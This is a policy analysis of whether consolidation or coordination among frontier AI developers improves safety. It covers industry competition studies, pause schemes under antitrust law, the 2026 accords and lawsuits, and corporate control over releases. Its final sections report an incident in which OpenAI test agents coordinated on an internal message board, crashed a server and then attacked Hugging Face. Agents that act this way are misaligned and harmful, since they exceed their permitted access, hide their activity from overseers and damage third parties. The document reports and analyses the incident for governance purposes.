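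Boyd and de Nicoló (2005) replied to Keeley in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* by looking at lending. They called the evidence "mixed" and argued that concentration can make banks riskier. A bank with few rivals can charge its borrowers more, and borrowers with more interest to pay may take bigger risks to cover it. *Loan Market Competition and Bank Risk-Taking* answered that when competition makes borrowers safer, banks switch to riskier lending and more than cancel out the benefit. Boyd, De Nicolò and Jalal (2006), in *Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, attributed part of the confusion to the data, since most studies had a good measure of risk or of competition but not both. Keeley's mechanism is plausible, but the research doesn't establish that having fewer banks makes banking safer.

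The evidence from airlines is about profitability rather than the number of competitors. In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), Nancy Rose studied 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. Less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents and other safety incidents, and the link was strongest among the smaller ones. But poor management could explain both the low profits and the accidents. The government also controlled fares until 1978, so for most of the period price competition can't have been the main reason some airlines earned less than others.

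### Does one rule fit all five?

A simple rule would be that competition improves safety when buyers can see how safe a product is and would bear the harm themselves, and worsens it when buyers gain from leniency or outsiders bear the harm.

| Industry | Does the customer want safety? | Can the customer see it? | Who bears most of the harm? | What the studies found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
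| Emissions tests | No, owners want a pass | Yes | People who breathe the air | More rivals, more leniency |
| Credit ratings | No, issuers want a high rating | Yes | Investors | More competition, less accuracy, though a later study disagrees |
| Hospitals | Yes | Partly | Patients | More competition, fewer deaths |
| Banks | Insured depositors have little reason to care | Hardly | The deposit insurer | Lower charter values, more risk, though economists disagree about competition |
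| Airlines | Yes | Hardly | Passengers and crew | Lower profits, more accidents |

The rule explains the difference between garages and hospitals well. Both had fixed prices and had to compete for customers on quality, which meant a passed test to drivers and good treatment to patients.

But the rule doesn't fully explain the hospital results. In a survey that Gaynor and colleagues cite, patients choosing a hospital cared most about factors such as infections and cleanliness. Yet the reform had no measurable effect on waiting times or on rates of MRSA, a common hospital infection. Deaths from heart attacks did fall, although ambulances take these patients to the nearest hospital, so they don't choose one. The most likely explanation is that competition improved how hospitals were run overall, including in ways that patients never compare. The American Economic Association mentions a 2015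 study in which English hospitals facing more competition were also better managed.

The rule also leaves out prices. In 2003, when purchasers still negotiated them, heart attack deaths were higher where hospitals had more rivals, although patients bore the harm then too. Gaynor and colleagues explain that if a regulator sets the price above the cost of treatment, hospitals can compete only on quality. Where prices are unregulated, economic theory gives no general prediction about quality, because a company can win customers by charging less instead of improving quality. AI developers set their own prices, so the hospital result may not carry over to them.

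The evidence also doesn't show how many competitors are best. Becker and Milbourn mention research on insurance company ratings, which improved when a second rating agency arrived. They conclude that reputation probably works best with a modest amount of competition. Among New York's garages, by contrast, the first rival did the most damage.

Finally, the rule doesn't account for a company's wealth. The banks Keeley studied took more risk when they had less to lose, and the poorer airlines in Rose's study had more accidents. Both findings suggest that a company's finances affect its safety even if its customers stay the same.

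### Why drug makers do not race to the bottom

Drug companies compete to be first, patients can't judge a pill by looking at it, and a bad one can do severe harm, so competition should do little for drug safety. Askell and colleagues credited regulation, liability and customers with preventing a race to the bottom, because together they set a minimum standard that rivals can't undercut. They did not test this explanation, but it fits how the industry works. In the United States, no company can sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration has approved it after reviewing the trials, which can show risks that patients can't see.

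Askell and colleagues expected these pressures to be weaker for AI. Buyers would struggle to assess complex models, and regulators might do no better, because even a model's developer can't always predict how it will fail. Much of the harm would fall on people who weren't customers, and some of it would be too spread out or too large for any company to compensate. Developers might also leave a country that regulated them strictly.

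### Which conditions hold for frontier AI in 2026

For everyday faults, AI developers are in roughly the same position as English hospitals. A business that uses an AI agent suffers from the agent's mistakes and often notices them. Competition probably helps here, though Gray Swan's cheating rates suggest it works slowly.

The conditions don't hold for the dangers that worry governments most, such as help with biological weapons. Customers can't see these dangers and would seldom be the ones harmed. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the harm fell on another company, and no customer could have prevented it by choosing a different product. Catastrophes are also rare, so a developer could neglect the risk for years without damaging its reputation, much as a rating agency can.

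Safeguards can hinder biologists and security researchers with legitimate questions, so a model that refuses less is more useful to them as well as to criminals. A developer with strict safeguards could lose these customers to a laxer one. The escape clauses in several safety frameworks would then let leniency spread among developers, as it does among garages. New York's new garages responded most to competition, and xAI, the newest of the five American frontier developers, had the lowest transparency score among them in 2025, though one company is not enough to establish a pattern.

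AI regulation is stricter than it was in 2019 but still much less strict than drug approval. Developers give the government early access to their models voluntarily, and California's SB 53 lets them decide most of what goes into their safety frameworks. The government has intervened on particular models, such as GPT-5.6, but a developer can't know in advance whether its rivals will be treated the same way, so these interventions don't yet set a common minimum standard.

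Anthropic's owners would lose a great deal if a scandal or a ban destroyed the company. By Keeley's reasoning, that should make the company careful, and a merger that raised its expected profits should make it more so. This is the best support the industry studies give to consolidation. The argument is weaker for the largest risks, because the public would bear most of the harm, as a deposit insurer bears the losses of a failed bank. Rose's findings seem most relevant to the Chinese developers, many of which are small and in a price war.

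A single merger would probably not change much. If leniency among developers followed the pattern of the New York garages, the first few rivals would cause most of the damage, and going from five American developers to four would undo little of it. If developers behaved more like hospitals, the merger would worsen everyday quality.

The evidence from garages and rating agencies applies most directly to the companies and nonprofits that evaluate AI models, since they are assessors too. Garages and rating agencies were lenient because their customers could go elsewhere. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own embedded evaluators and negotiated what each could publish. If many evaluators competed for that access, the ones that promised more lenient reports might get it. Some American states avoid this problem in car inspections by running the test sites themselves. Government bodies such as AISI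 and CAISI could do the same for AI, provided that developers couldn't choose a more lenient tester instead.

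## How a few developers could coordinate, and what antitrust law allows

Developers could stop racing each other without merging if they agreed to slow down together. That would leave several independent teams able to check one another's claims. Each developer would be tempted to cheat on the agreement, a problem that economists have studied mostly in cartels.

### Why small groups find it easier to agree

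Suppose *n* equally good developers agree to hold back and split a yearly profit of 1 between them, so each earns 1/*n*. A developer that secretly races ahead takes the whole profit until the others notice, *T* years later. After that they all race, and nobody earns anything. If developers discount future profits at a rate *r*, cheating is worth (1 − e^(−rT))/r and keeping the agreement is worth 1/(rn). The agreement lasts only if

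n ≤ 1/(1 − e^(−rT))

With the 30% discount rate from the earlier example of two developers pacing each other, this gives:

| Time before the others notice | Most developers that can keep the agreement |
| --- | --- |
| 2 years | 2 |
| 1 year | 3 |
| 6 months | 7 |
| 3 months | 13 |

If cheating takes a year to discover, the five American frontier developers can't sustain the agreement, even if two of them merge. If it takes six months, all five can. Better monitoring would therefore help more than a merger. The calculation overstates the gain from cheating, since a cheat would win only some of its rivals' customers. It also assumes that the developers are equal. In practice the one with the smallest share of the profits has the most to gain from cheating, so the agreement holds only if that developer has reason to keep it.

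Small groups are also easier to inspect. If every developer inspects every other, five developers need 20 inspections and three need six. A shared auditor could cover five developers with five inspections.

Like AI developers making a safety agreement, five cement makers that agree to produce less and charge more need a small membership, a way to detect cheating and a punishment for it. A court that looked only at how a safety agreement worked would struggle to tell it from a cartel.

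### Pauses tied to test results

The researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in 2023 that links pauses to safety tests. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, calls it the most developed proposal of its kind and describes how it works:

1. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
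3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the dangerous capability and look for ways to reduce the risk.
5. Work resumes once the models meet defined safety thresholds.

The third step, a shared pause, separates the scheme from an ordinary safety framework. Without it, a developer that tests its models honestly loses ground to competitors each time one fails, so it has a reason to test leniently. If everyone pauses, it loses much less ground. But somebody has to decide which models count as similar, and a developer with a model halfway through training would want a narrow definition.

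Alaga and Schuett describe several ways developers could coordinate pauses. In the voluntary version, each developer decides for itself whether to pause, and only public pressure pushes it to do so. In the contractual version, developers sign an agreement that obliges them to pause. In the auditor-run version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses.

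In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all developers to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands signed it, but no developer paused. Felstead thinks this was because none could be confident the others would follow. Anthropic gave the same reason in an essay on AI that designs its own successors, published shortly before Felstead's June 2026 article. It expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, but thought that pausing alone would only change which developer was ahead. It also wanted any agreement to settle in advance what triggers a pause, what ends it and who judges disputes.

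### What section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American antitrust law of 1890, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, whatever the companies' reasons. These include price-fixing and, usually, agreements to limit output.

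The Supreme Court stated this rule in NCAA v. Board of Regents (1984), a case about limits on televised college football. The Court applied the rule of reason instead, because teams can't play a season without agreeing on some things, but it still struck down the limits. Developers could try a similar argument, that nobody can sell safe frontier AI unless competitors cooperate. They would have to convince a court of this even though they already sell their products without cooperating.

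In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), the society defended its ethical code's ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to poor engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Under the rule of reason, companies can defend an agreement by showing that it helps competition, but they can't argue that competition itself is harmful. Developers defending a pause therefore couldn't rely on their main reason for it, that racing is dangerous. They would do better to argue that customers get a more reliable product.

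Felstead applies these rules to each version of the scheme.

| Version | Do competitors agree with each other? | Legal risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary | No, each decides alone | Low |
| Contractual | Yes, to limit what they develop and sell | High, and a court might find it illegal per se |
| Auditor-run | Not directly, but one developer's failed test stops another's work | Lower than for a contract, but still a problem |
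| Required by statute | No, each obeys the law | Largely gone |

The commitments, notification, verification and penalties that would make a pause work are also what a plaintiff would cite as proof of an agreement. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product. A company's lawyers still have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and state attorneys general who can sue regardless of what the federal government decides. The company's lawyers may therefore advise against a pause that would eventually have survived in court.

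Developers can slow down together without an agreement. American courts don't treat parallel behaviour alone as a conspiracy, so a company may watch its rivals and slow down when they do. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, each developer likewise responds only to what it sees. Embedded evaluators who publish their findings could therefore make pacing easier without a contract, and this works better when there are fewer developers to watch.

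Under antitrust law, a single company can't conspire with itself. If OpenAI and Anthropic merged, the new company could therefore pause any of its models, but as separate companies they can't safely sign a contract to do so. The race models leave out this legal advantage of consolidation. But regulators would have to allow the merger, and Google, Meta and SpaceX would still be free to race.

In its charter, OpenAI promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it, an arrangement halfway between a merger and a pause. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) points out that OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing, but helping the other company would probably require that company's consent. Carrying out the clause might then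 break section 1. The charter doesn't define which projects would qualify or what "close" means, so the question may never come up.

### What developers can already do together

Most safety cooperation carries much less antitrust risk than a pause. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly released models. Felstead suggests that they may have left out unreleased models for fear of regulators, although protecting trade secrets would also explain it. Cross-testing would be most useful for unreleased models, because developers can still change the release if they find a danger.

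Several existing laws and procedures could give developers more cover:

- The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees the rule of reason for joint research and can limit damages to the actual loss. It excludes agreements that restrict output, so Congress would have to amend it to cover pauses.
- The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts companies that share information about cyber threats. It may already cover some AI safety research, but Felstead thinks an explicit exemption would be wiser.
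- The Justice Department reviews planned collaborations on request and tells companies how it would apply the law to them.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also had guidelines on when competitors may work together, but withdrew them in December 2024 over the dissent of Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC. The agencies have since opened an inquiry into new guidance, and several submissions asked them to protect cooperation on AI safety.

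MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reported in November that the cybersecurity exemption would lapse on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renewed it. The House had voted to extend it to 2035 as part of the annual defence bill.

### The talks of September 2026

By the summer, developers were already publicly discussing a slowdown. In July, the leading ones signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

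In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed a three-part plan on 12 September 2026. The first part was embedded evaluators, which Anthropic adopted alone. The second was for frontier developers in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". The third was for democratic governments to seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. He made the proposal then because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet. He thought that even an extra year or two of safety research would greatly reduce the danger.

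Amodei acknowledged that some of this would be "legally challenging". He asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, endorsed versions of the idea within hours (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

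OpenAI then disagreed that a waiver was needed. Altman said on 14 September that the company did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day Chris Lehane, its policy chief, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been discussing safety for several weeks and needed no waiver to do so. But OpenAI and Anthropic may have meant different things. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting, describes the talks as cooperation on safety, not a broader deal to slow development. On Felstead's analysis, Lehane could be right about the talks and Amodei right that limits on pace would need legal protection.

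Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI unit on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. They argue that an agreement to slow down makes their subscriptions worth less. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the plaintiffs treat the essay as an offer and the public replies of Amodei's rivals as acceptance, and that the complaint contains no leaked documents. The plaintiffs also use Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that he knew the legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as evidence of intent. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

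The plaintiffs' case looks difficult to win, because endorsing a slower pace is not the same as agreeing to one, and all four companies kept launching products in October. But the plaintiffs are seeking triple damages on behalf of every paying subscriber in the country. Felstead predicted in June that a formal pause would lead to this kind of class action, and this one was filed before anyone had signed an agreement.

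Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* summarises a report by The Information that the three companies were also planning an industry standards body. Altman reportedly told OpenAI's staff that the companies would have to create it without relying on the US government to lead. Yet on 21 September OpenAI called for American-led international standards (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). In July the White House had considered a watchdog modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private body that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Government supervision would make it harder for the companies to use a standards body against smaller rivals.

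The talks do not seem to have given the companies a way to check on each other, since OpenAI was still complaining on 30 November that it could not tell how careful its rivals were.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump, who had dismissed fears of AI destroying humanity as a "hoax" in mid-September, signed an accord on frontier AI with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and with Greg Brockman of OpenAI. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes its four layers of control: each company must monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of the results. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards.

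The accord is fairly safe under section 1 of the Sherman Act because none of its four layers limits how fast a company develops its models, and each company promises to control its own work. The regular meetings are riskier if participants move from discussing testing methods to discussing release dates. Trump's signature wouldn't protect the companies, because the Supreme Court held in a 1940 case about oil companies that officials' tacit approval doesn't exempt competitors from the Act.

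Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord is not legally binding, carries no penalties and doesn't specify what an evaluator must test. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* argues that it has more force than that, because a company that breaks a public promise could face action from the FTC. This is plausible, since Ferguson had said in August that the FTC's work on AI concentrated on companies that exaggerate what their products can do, but the FTC would first have to learn that a company had broken its promise.

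In November ten AI companies and six governments signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security", which includes promises to develop common technical standards and allow some independent testing. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, the French developer Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed, and nobody had explained how the call would be enforced. Google and Meta had signed the American accord, so developers now have two overlapping sets of promises with different signatories.

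### The objection that big companies are protecting themselves

Ferguson was the first senior official to respond to the request for a waiver. On 15 September he said that he was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, but that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports his argument that regulation keeps new companies out of the market and an exemption lets existing ones cooperate, so together they would "insulate their incumbency from challenge". By October the Trump administration was calling the request "moat-digging", according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

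Economists use the term regulatory capture when an industry gets the rules meant to restrain it written in its own favour. In October 2025, before the waiver, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear. Sacks was arguing against state regulation and Ferguson mainly against the exemption, but both think the largest developers are recommending rules that would benefit themselves.

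Aidan Gomez, who co-founded the competing developer Cohere, objected that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" should not write the rules for AI under an antitrust waiver. Cohere later signed the Paris call alongside Anthropic and OpenAI, so he seems to accept common standards but object to who would set them.

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that only rich companies could afford the rules Amodei wants, and questions the evaluators' independence. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but some of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy. That foundation's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario Amodei's sister. The article adds that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. This is an opinion piece, and METR's harsh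 review of Anthropic's risk report in October doesn't look like a favour. But evaluators' independence matters for the auditor-run version of the pausing scheme, because one evaluator's verdict could stop work at several companies and Anthropic's rivals would want an auditor with no such ties.

The Accenture figure also gives a rough idea of how much rules might favour big companies. At $200 million a year, the contract costs about half a percent of what Anthropic now spends on computing power. For a newcomer spending $1 billion a year on computing power, the same service would cost a fifth of that amount. A law could require something cheaper, but any requirement that costs every company the same takes a larger share of a smaller company's budget.

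Other critics think an exemption is unnecessary. Antitrust experts told Reuters that existing doctrines already allow companies to coordinate on preventing catastrophic risks, and several pointed to a past statement by the antitrust authorities that sharing cybersecurity information is legal. This argument is convincing for threat information, testing methods and incident reports, but much less so for an agreement on pace, because of the Professional Engineers ruling. The issue was still open in mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether a joint slowdown needs special protection or whether existing law already distinguishes genuine safety work from collusion.

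The antitrust exemption closest to becoming law would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed it in July. Bloomberg's source said it had gone into the annual defence bill, which Congress was still negotiating at the end of November. It would protect the kind of conversation Lehane thought was already legal, but not the limits on pace that Amodei had asked for help with.

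### Rules that Congress writes

A law that limited the pace of development would avoid most of the antitrust problem. If Congress required developers to stop at certain capability thresholds, each company would be obeying the law rather than conspiring with its rivals. Developers may also lobby for such a law together, since the Supreme Court held in the 1960s that the Sherman Act doesn't forbid joint petitions to the government, even when the petitioners hope to hurt competitors. A law would also bind companies that would never join a voluntary agreement, which is the reason Amodei gave for why regulating all American frontier developers would be the most effective way to pace them.

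A legal requirement also partly answers Ferguson. The companies need no exemption, so the combination that worries him disappears, and officials, not competitors, set the limits. The barrier to entry remains, and its size depends on who has to follow the rules.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House on 23 July, would base a company's duties on what its AI systems can do. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), companies that train frontier models would have to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept outside review. Companies that only use other developers' AI would have the lightest duties, so most start-ups would avoid the main costs. A company trying to reach the frontier would face those costs, although it would already be spending billions on training. The rules could still hurt it if they applied in full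 from its first frontier model, before it had revenue to pay for them.

The package of bills that includes the FRONTIER Act would also, for three years, override state laws on how companies build AI models. Developers would benefit from having one set of rules, but the public would lose some state protections, such as California's requirement to publish summaries of training data. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how strict the federal rules turn out to be.

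On 30 November Amodei published an outline of a law that goes further. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the law would require developers to assess risks before each training run, before using a model internally and before releasing it. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models and could block dangerous ones. Evaluators would work inside each company. Amodei also wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build its successor, and to meet safety thresholds before advancing further.

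The antitrust risk of a waiting period depends on how it is imposed. Anthropic can impose one on itself, and is trying 14 days. A contract with OpenAI requiring both companies to wait 90 days would risk being found per se illegal. If Congress required all developers to wait 90 days, neither company would have an antitrust problem.

A few hours later, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on superintelligence that are vaguer than Amodei's but also leave the decision to society. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* quotes Amodei calling his company's six-week delay "very substantial", given that the leading American developers are seldom more than a few months apart. By that standard, any developer that alone waited 60 to 90 days before each new generation would fall too far behind its competitors, which is his case for making the wait law.

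Some critics consider even this too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amodei rejects a ban or a full pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build such systems first.

An American law would not bind Chinese developers, so it could slow the American leaders only for as long as they were willing to let their lead shrink. Amodei therefore supports three bills to tighten chip export controls. The Chinese state newspaper China Daily called his September plan a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". Export controls may give American developers more time to pace themselves, but the controls also make it harder to persuade China to join the third part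 of Amodei's plan.

Congress has several other bills to choose from. Senator Mark Warner's bill would set up a framework for testing frontier models before release, and Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran want developers to be able to shut down their most powerful systems. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would require safeguards and give the federal government a role in testing. OpenAI has said it is open to the Senate negotiators' proposal and supports the House framework behind the FRONTIER Act.

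None of these is likely to become law quickly. In September the FRONTIER Act was still waiting for a committee hearing, and any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January has to be reintroduced. Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Senate Democrats are four short of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate and far short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, so a law on pacing would need Republican support and probably Trump's signature.

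## What a change of owner does to release caution and publication

No federal law sets the pace of AI releases, so each developer still decides when to release a model, and whoever controls the developer influences that decision. Advocates of consolidation expect a rich owner to give researchers time, while opponents expect a new owner to want to recover its investment. Google's purchase of DeepMind, Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and SpaceX's takeover of xAI offer some evidence for each view.

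### How control reaches a release

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, the directors hire and dismiss the chief executive, and the chief executive approves products. An owner can therefore change how cautiously the company releases models by choosing a chief executive who shares its priorities, without deciding on individual releases. Two of the five American frontier developers have added to this chain of control.

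| Developer | Who controls the votes | Who can stop a release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Its nonprofit foundation appoints every director | The chief executive or a delegate decides, but the foundation's safety committee can halt it |
| Anthropic | Seven co-founders on general matters, while a trust elects most directors | Management, unless the board steps in |
| Google | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who hold just over half | Management |
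| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | Musk |

Directors at Google, Meta and SpaceX could not hold back a model for long against the wishes of the founders who elect them. At OpenAI, a committee that doesn't answer to the chief executive has written authority to halt a release. Anthropic's position is less clear. Kevin Frazier, a specialist in AI law at the University of Texas, said he had seen no explicit mandate for the board to decide on a powerful but dangerous model (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*).

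Owners and lenders also influence releases through money. A developer that has promised to pay for computing power needs income by the time the bills arrive, and delaying a model delays that income. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), $69.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due within 12 months. If those payments are spread evenly, about $8 billion would fall due during a six-week delay like the one Anthropic announced in November. The company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments before its listing raised about $79 billion more, so it can easily afford such a delay.

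Anthropic may later find it harder to delay a release. It expects to pay suppliers about $448 billion by the end of 2030, averaging roughly $116 billion a year after the first 12 months. Its annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $68 billion. Having to grow this much to pay its suppliers gives it a strong reason to release its next model on time, whoever its directors are.

### DeepMind

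Google bought DeepMind, a London start-up, in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. The founders got Google to agree to keep DeepMind's technology out of weapons and surveillance and to set up an ethics board, but Google never named the board's members. DeepMind's managers then spent years seeking a separate legal structure, similar to a nonprofit's, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks and that a board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

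From 2014 on, Google could stop any DeepMind release or insist on one, but for years it rarely did either. DeepMind published more after the purchase than before, including its Go-playing program in 2016 and, in 2021, the code of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Google could also afford to lose money on research. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt.

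Google was cautious about chatbots as well. It showed its LaMDA model in 2021 and let only small groups try it. In September 2022, DeepMind described Sparrow, a chatbot trained to follow safety rules, but did not release it. Advocates of consolidation would predict such caution from a rich owner with no close rival.

The caution ended when OpenAI launched a rival, ChatGPT, in November 2022. Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public the following March, and in April 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, to speed up its work. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and requiring researchers to get approval from several colleagues. One researcher said they could not imagine the company publishing the transformer design today. Google DeepMind said it still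 published hundreds of papers a year.

Google published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, but it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before the model's safety report. In February 2025 it dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance, which had matched its promise to DeepMind's founders.

Few safety researchers left over the merger. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who worked at Google Brain, resigned days later so that he could speak freely about AI's dangers, but he said Google had acted responsibly. The sharpest dispute over publication came before the merger and involved no change of ownership. In 2020 and 2021, Google forced out the two leaders of its ethical AI team after a quarrel over a paper on the risks of language models.

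DeepMind's new publication rules came 11 years after Google bought it and little more than two years after ChatGPT's release, so rivalry explains them better than ownership does. The purchase still mattered, because ChatGPT threatened Google's search business and DeepMind by then had no legal means of staying out of the competition.

### OpenAI before 2025

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a company that capped investors' returns, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. Microsoft received no vote, and the nonprofit's board could still dismiss the chief executive.

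OpenAI's move towards closed models started before Microsoft invested in it. In February 2019 it held back the full version of its GPT-2 model for fear of misuse, then released the weights in November, after the investment. It described GPT-3 in a detailed paper in 2020 but sold access to the model and gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to the technology. When it released GPT-4 in 2023, it disclosed neither the model's size nor its training data, and cited competition as well as safety.

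Microsoft's licence let it bypass OpenAI's own checks, even though it was an investor with no vote in OpenAI. In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India before the two companies' joint safety board had reviewed it, as Microsoft confirmed to the New York Times in 2024.

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors had the legal right to do this, but Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many employees were waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion and might have collapsed without him. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

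Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review blamed a breakdown in trust, not a dispute about safety, so the episode doesn't show investors overturning a decision to hold back a dangerous model. But it does show that a board with legal authority can still lose to staff and investors, who might also unite against a board that tried to stop a profitable release.

Safety staff left OpenAI before and after the dismissal. Anthropic's founders left in 2020 and 2021. In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led a team researching how to control AI smarter than people, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee the same month, and in September 2024 made it an independent committee of the board.

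### OpenAI's restructuring and its safety committee

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. It needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object, because they supervise the charity that controlled it. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI agreed to the following:

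- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The safety committee can halt a release even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair can't sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings.
- The nonprofit must give the state 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control.

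Most of these powers predate the restructuring. The committee's authority dates from September 2024, and the memorandum describes the power to halt releases as one the committee "has and will continue to have". The main change is that an outside party, the state, now has standing to complain, since it and OpenAI agreed to settle disputes under the memorandum in a San Francisco court.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the original restructuring plan, quotes testimony from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model and that its requests for more data had caused other delays. He said the company had not resisted. This is the best evidence that a formal veto can slow a frontier developer. But Kolter did not say which models the committee delayed, for how long, or whether it acted before or after the restructuring.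 The public heard about the delays only because a rival sued OpenAI.

The summer of 2026 was a harder test. Not For Private Gain reports that the agents that later attacked Hugging Face had been using an improvised message board inside OpenAI since 12 May. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company patched it and resumed the tests three days later. Around 700 agents later took part in the attack, and OpenAI did not realise for a week that its models were responsible.

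Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the safety committee heard any of the warnings. It has explicit power to halt releases, but these models were still in testing. Its broader right of approval also covers safety in development, but OpenAI hasn't published how it interprets that right. The committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Such a committee can delay a finished model that managers bring to it, but it depends on those managers to learn what happens in training.

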